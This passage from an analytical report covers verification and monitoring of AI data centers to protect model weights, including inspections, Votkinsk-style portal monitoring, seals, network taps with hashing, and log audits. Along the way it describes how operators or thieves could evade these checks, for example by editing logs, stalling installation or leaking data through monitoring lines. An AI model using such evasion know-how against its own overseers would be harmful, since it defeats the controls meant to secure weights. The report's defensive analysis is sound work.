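A thief could also exploit surprise visits by posing as an inspector, because guards have to admit strangers nobody is expecting. The operator should keep photographs and fingerprints of every approved inspector and call the inspectorate on a number it already has. These checks might take ten minutes, which is long enough for an operator to unplug a cable. An inspector could shorten the delay by enrolling at the site's gate during an earlier announced visit.

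### Why some visits should still be announced

Some tests have to be arranged in advance. Switching off an encryptor can interrupt work at two sites, and a careless test could halt a training run that has been going for weeks. The operator may have to schedule a pause, bring in a specialist or move work to other machines. Inspectors who arrive unannounced would have to skip such tests or risk causing expensive damage.

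The right people may also be away. The inspector will learn little from the drive inventory if the only person who understands it is on vacation. If nobody on the night shift can open a locked cage, the inspector can't tell whether the operator is stalling. With a few weeks' notice, staff can prepare the records and arrange to be there, so the operator has fewer excuses for missing evidence.

An announced visit can also improve security, because it gives the operator a deadline. If the operator rebuilds a weak wall before the inspector arrives, that improvement remains after the visit. Adding guards has a smaller benefit, because the operator may withdraw them once the inspector leaves.

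The Additional Protocol shows how to combine announced and short-notice inspections. The government may know that a routine inspection is coming, but not which other places on the site the inspectors will ask to see at two hours' notice. A week-long inspection of a data center could work the same way. Inspectors would schedule the difficult tests in advance, but would not say beforehand which doors they will try at night.

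Separate surprise visits can be much smaller. A team of eight on site for two weeks uses 80 person-days. If two inspectors each need one day on site and two for travel, the same 80 person-days would cover 13 short visits. Replacing one of a site's two long visits with 13 short ones at random times would give a 66 percent chance of arriving during a one-month fault, compared with 15 percent for two random visits. Two people can't inspect a whole data center in a day, so they should concentrate on what an operator could fix before an announced visit. They could count the guards, follow the boundary cables and check the cameras nearest the weights, leaving the walls and the full inventory to the larger team.

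## Proposals for monitoring AI data centers between visits

Even a data center that gets 13 one-day visits a year has no inspector on site for the other 352 days. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, dealt with a similar gap by having inspectors live beside the plants they monitored. The treaty banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors watched the gate of a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, 24 hours a day. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Utah.

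### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk plant still made the SS-25, a missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like the SS-20's, and it left the plant in a similar canister on a similar railcar. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, the SS-25 had three stages instead of two, and its second stage was 20 centimeters longer. The inspectors had to tell the two missiles apart without entering the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, scan it with an imaging device, and look inside eight canisters a year.

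*Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes shifts of one duty officer and three inspectors. They always worked in pairs, and they patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter as well as the gate. They compiled their measurements in a monthly report, with one original for each government.

The scanner did not come into regular use until March 1990, 20 months after the inspectors arrived. Soviet officials had objected to its X-ray safety procedures and to the way it stored images. In March, three missile railcars left without a scan, although the inspectors looked inside one canister. The US secretary of state protested, and the two governments sent experts to the plant to settle the procedures. An AI operator could stall in the same way while its data center ran unmonitored, so details such as where recordings are kept should be settled before its license takes effect.

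INF monitoring ended in May 2001, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defense agency that ran the site. START didn't allow the scanner, so inspectors measured the canisters and recorded the unique identifier on each missile.

The gate was worth watching because a missile was so large that it could hardly leave any other way. Inspectors could also ignore most of the traffic because it was too small to carry a missile. Under START, the host had to declare any covered object large enough to be a missile at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*.

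Monitoring the gate of a data center would catch someone wheeling out a server and might catch someone carrying a drive, but it would have to include checks of even the smallest objects. If 300 people leave each day and each search takes two minutes, the searches take ten hours of work a day and can still miss a small drive. A thief could also send the weights out over the network, so monitoring has to cover every cable that leaves the site.

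### Jointly monitored exits and cameras

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the Votkinsk approach to AI chips. Everything entering or leaving a data center would pass through exits that both sides monitor. The study rates this highly feasible within two years, since fences and cameras already exist and mainly need to be shared. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside the building and point them at the chips. START set a precedent by letting the visiting side put television cameras at the gate, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*.

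The exits and cameras are meant to stop chips from being diverted to a secret data center. The study notes that joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk of someone moving weights improperly, but treats such monitoring as outside the scope of its discussion of exits. It also considers keeping weights in the data center where the developer trained them, so that inspectors know where the model is running. It rates the feasibility of this as only "medium" and estimates that it is one to five years away. The security would have to hold even against insiders working for the host country, which might want to move the weights itself.

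The cameras would be more useful for weight security if they covered the drive bays, the storeroom and the panels where outside cables arrive. 500 cameras record 4.4 million hours of video a year, which is too much to watch in full. If a hall replaces 3,000 devices a year, a reviewer could watch five minutes of video around each replacement in 250 hours, or around a random tenth of them in 25 hours. The reviewer should also watch some clips from times when no work was scheduled, because a theft would probably not appear in the repair schedule.

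Tamper-evident seals suit equipment that nobody should touch between visits. The inspector could seal the spare fibers that cross the boundary, the device that caps outbound data, and the unused ports on network switches. Each seal needs a number and a feature that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern that the inspector photographs. At the next visit, the operator would have to explain any broken or replaced seal. Seals would therefore expose an operator who connects a spare fiber after one inspection and disconnects it before the next. They are much less useful on racks that technicians open every week, because the inspector would find hundreds of broken seals with innocent explanations. A skilled attacker may also have months to practice copying a seal.

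### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify which models, data and code a country uses when it runs thousands of AI chips for months. The six are security features in the chips, network taps (devices that copy passing traffic), sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

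Tamper-evident cameras support these layers by showing whether anyone has physically interfered with the chips. The cameras might have sealed housings and sign their footage cryptographically, so that altered footage fails a check. A signature doesn't show that the lens had a clear view, so during a visit the inspector can walk past a few cameras and check that the walk appears in the recordings.

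The layers differ a lot in how well they would detect the theft of weights. Power sensors would hardly help, because copying a file uses very little power compared with training a model. Network taps are more promising. If taps on the outside links log a random 1 percent of the traffic, the log would contain about 20 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte theft. A thief would encrypt the data, so the logged data might look like noise, but the inspector could ask the operator to decrypt it or explain what it was.

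Whistleblowing and interviews are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. A secret training run might involve 50 people. If each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If only two people know about a forbidden cable, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and a thief acting alone has no accomplice who could report the theft. These methods are therefore better at exposing a weakness that many employees have noticed, such as guards who never check alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest giving staff regular in-person contact with inspectors, anonymous reporting channels and possibly rewards. Any of these could bring in a report months before the next visit.

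### Recording network traffic without reading it

A 2026 working paper from MIRI comes closest to monitoring the cables. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants rival governments to be able to check what each other's AI systems have been doing, including whether they ran only approved models for permitted uses. The design works roughly like this:

1. A tap copies the traffic on each network link that leaves a group of AI servers. It turns each batch of data into a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint.
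2. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the inspectorate. The operator gets an identical copy of what the tap sends and recalculates the hashes to make sure it isn't smuggling anything out.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into isolated computers on site, and fails the check if the data is missing or produces a different hash.
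5. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the AI computation that supposedly produced the data. They release a result only if they agree.

The rule that nearly all outgoing traffic should be explainable is the most useful part for weight security. If a batch is supposed to contain a model's answers, repeating the computation should produce the same answers, and a piece of the weights would not match. The record also lets an inspector check in December what left the building on a particular night in March, because altered data would no longer match the hash that the inspectorate already holds.

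The inspectorate is much more likely to sample part of a theft if it selects traffic by volume rather than by time. If a thief copies 2 terabytes in 27 minutes, checking 3,000 random moments in the year gives only a 14 percent chance of sampling the theft while it is happening. If the link carries 300 terabytes that year, the theft makes up 0.67 percent of the data, and 450 randomly chosen batches of equal size give a 95 percent chance of including part of it.

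A cap on outbound data makes the job easier still. With the 0.5-megabit cap, the operator could keep the entire year's record on one 2-terabyte drive, and an uncompressed theft would fill nearly all of it. (That drive would need as much protection as the weights, since after a theft it would contain them.)

The design depends heavily on guards and inspectors. Cankaya assumes that someone continuously monitors the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Inspectors would also check random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. The parts that split the light are simple enough to examine under a microscope, and inspectors could swap one out and take it to a laboratory. If someone connects a server to a cable with no tap, the weights can leave through that cable without affecting the hashes. The whole record therefore depends on every boundary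 cable having a tap, which a visitor can check by tracing the cables.

A mismatch could come from cheating, but also from a software fault or a stray bit flip. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every bug as a violation. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Most of the system's parts exist, but the complete system is still a design, and nobody has tested it against a determined attacker.

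As with tamper-evident hardware, the risk of later detection deters the operator more than it deters a foreign thief. But an operator that learns in December that its weights were stolen in March can at least close the route the thief used and warn its government.

### From a date to a period

Auditors of ordinary companies already distinguish between evidence about a single date and evidence about a period. In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, they assess whether a company's controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also assess whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

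For a Type 2 report, the auditor asks for a list of every occasion when a control should have operated, then checks a sample. Suppose a data center requires two signatures whenever a drive leaves the hall, and 3,000 drives left last year. If 5 percent of the records lack the second signature, checking 60 records at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those. A Type 1 audit might look only at the written rule and one completed form.

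At each visit, an inspector could audit the whole period since the last audit. Otherwise, an operator could offer its best six months and leave the rest of the year unexamined. Like other checks based on random samples, this audit is good at revealing lapses in routine practice but would probably miss a single theft.

The list may also be incomplete. A thief who takes a drive doesn't add an entry to the register, so every entry the inspector checks can be correct. To find the missing entry, the inspector has to check records that the thief didn't write.

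### Comparing the logs

Most physical events in a data center leave traces in several systems. The table shows what an inspector might expect to find.

| Event | Door log and camera | Repair ticket | Server or network log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive replacement | A technician enters and goes to the rack | Names the rack and both drives | One serial number disappears, another appears |
| Drive copied and put back | Someone enters and goes to the rack | None | The same serial number disappears and returns |
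| Borrowed badge | The face doesn't match the badge | None, or in the badge owner's name | The badge owner may be logged in elsewhere |
| Forbidden cable | Someone stands at the cable panel | None | An unused port becomes active |
| Theft by a remote user | Nothing | None | A large or unusual transfer |

The inspector should start from the server log, because it is written automatically and will include events that nobody reported. For each drive that disappeared, there should be a ticket, a person at the rack and a record of where the drive went. The inspector can then work in the other direction, choosing night entries from the door log and asking what each person did. The clocks of the two systems have to agree. If the door system's clock is seven minutes fast, an honest technician may seem to have removed a drive before entering the room.

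Gaps in camera footage can also be informative. Suppose the camera outside the checkpoint room is out of service 1 percent of the time, and people enter the room at night 200 times a year. About two of those entries should happen during an outage. If eight did, the probability of at least that many happening by chance would be roughly one in 900, and the inspector should ask who knew the camera was down.

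These comparisons work well against a thief who controls only one system. For example, a technician with access to the ticket system can invent a repair but may be unable to delete the camera footage. The comparisons work much less well if the operator is hiding something and controls every log. The operator can write a false ticket, delete the footage and edit the door record to match, and could automate this with months to prepare, so matching logs would not rule out tampering.

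A daily hash would limit this. Every midnight the operator could send the inspectorate a single hash of that day's logs and the previous day's hash. At 32 bytes a day, a year's hashes would take up less than 12 kilobytes. If the operator later edited an entry from March, the hash for that day would no longer match. As with the mailbox declarations at nuclear plants, the operator could still write a false entry on the day itself, but it would have to do so before knowing which days the inspector will examine.

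Records kept by other companies are even more useful, because inspectors can compare them with the operator's own. The internet provider may have hourly traffic totals, and a separate security firm may keep its own shift records. If the operator reports 40 gigabytes leaving in a week and the provider counted 2,000, the inspector can see the discrepancy without knowing how the operator edited its log.

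### Whether inspection is ready

Ansari rates physical inspection "currently deployable", the top rating on a four-point scale. Miles Brundage and colleagues sound much less optimistic in an auditing framework that Ansari summarizes. They call the highest of their four assurance levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." That level includes short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive testing of samples, and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception.

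Ansari and Brundage and colleagues mostly assess different tasks. Ansari asks whether the technology for a visit exists, and it does, since inspectors have been entering nuclear plants for decades. Brundage and colleagues assess a whole package that should work against a company actively trying to deceive its auditor. They also count organizational obstacles, whereas Ansari's scale measures technical maturity, so a lack of trained inspectors or of a body to employ them doesn't lower a rating. They disagree little about the months between visits, because Ansari accepts that inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

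Ansari's rating may still be slightly generous. Ansari's method is to take the more cautious view when sources disagree, and one cited source, Wasil and colleagues, found that inspection methods need some further research, which fits the second tier better than the first.

How soon inspectors could check the security of model weights depends on what they have to report. With an operator's consent, two people could trace boundary cables and time the guards next month, but they could not certify that nobody had deceived them since the previous year. Monitoring the exits, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, is harder than the first task and easier than the second. It needs only existing equipment, but the study assumes substantial political will, and a government that hasn't agreed to a first visit is unlikely to accept permanent cameras.

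### Monitoring first, with visits as a backup

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University's arms control research sprint argued that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspection as a backstop. They analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015 and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspected each other directly.

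The figures show which methods inspectorates chose. A record of which methods caught cheating would be stronger evidence. An agency like the IAEA, with more than 1,300 facilities to cover, may use cameras because it can't station people at each one. Votkinsk also shows that two countries can monitor each other continuously when there are only a few sites to watch.

The monitoring network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would collect power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. Power and export data could help reveal an undeclared data center, but they wouldn't change when someone copies a model. A version for weight security would need taps, door logs and cameras on site. With that change, the order they recommend makes sense, since visits will almost never coincide with a theft. Visits would then mainly check that the monitoring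 equipment is still connected and reporting accurately.

Cost is a stronger objection to monitoring equipment than to resident inspectors. Cankaya wants the monitoring system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a data center with $10 billion of hardware, 1 percent is $100 million. Thirty resident inspectors would cost $3.9 million a year in salaries if each earned $130,000, the top of the range for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

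Finding the people is harder. Thirty residents at each of 40 data centers would be 1,200 people, about 12 times the number of inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons treaty. Many of the residents at Votkinsk were translators, technicians and support staff, so a data center could manage with fewer. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten, or 400 for all 40 sites. The work is dull, and DTRA rotated its staff after 3, 6 or 18 weeks. But watching a door doesn't require expertise in firmware, so an inspectorate could hire ordinary security staff as residents and save its few specialists for the visits.

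Monitoring also records things that operators want to keep secret. A camera pointed at a rack may capture a screen or a supplier's label, and a live feed would show a rival when the guards change shifts. The footage could stay on site in storage that opens only with both sides' keys, and inspectors would view only the clips they choose during a visit. The operator could then blur unrelated details under managed access, but would have to do it in front of the inspector.

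Every monitoring device is also a computer that someone could tamper with. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that both sides use simple, openly published designs, and that the operator scan the devices and take a random sample apart. They estimate that precise monitoring of computing could require a device for every AI chip, or millions worldwide. Protecting weights should need far fewer, because most of the taps can go on the links that cross the boundary.

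A line that carries hashes out of the building is a new outside connection that could leak data. Even if it can send only one 32-byte hash per second, it can leak about 1 gigabyte a year. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model that has been compressed to 20 gigabytes would take about 20 years. But an encryption key can fit in a single hash, so the operator has to recalculate every hash before it leaves, instead of checking a sample afterwards.

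The isolated computers in Cankaya's design are a more serious risk. They need a model's weights to repeat its work, so the inspectorate's own hardware would handle what the license protects. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter there, and argues that the room is small enough, perhaps three racks, to guard with extreme caution. An inspectorate concerned only with theft could leave that room out, keep the taps and the hashes, and have the operator open randomly chosen batches in front of an inspector at the next visit. No foreign hardware would then handle the weights, but the inspector would find it harder to tell whether an odd-looking batch contained hidden data.
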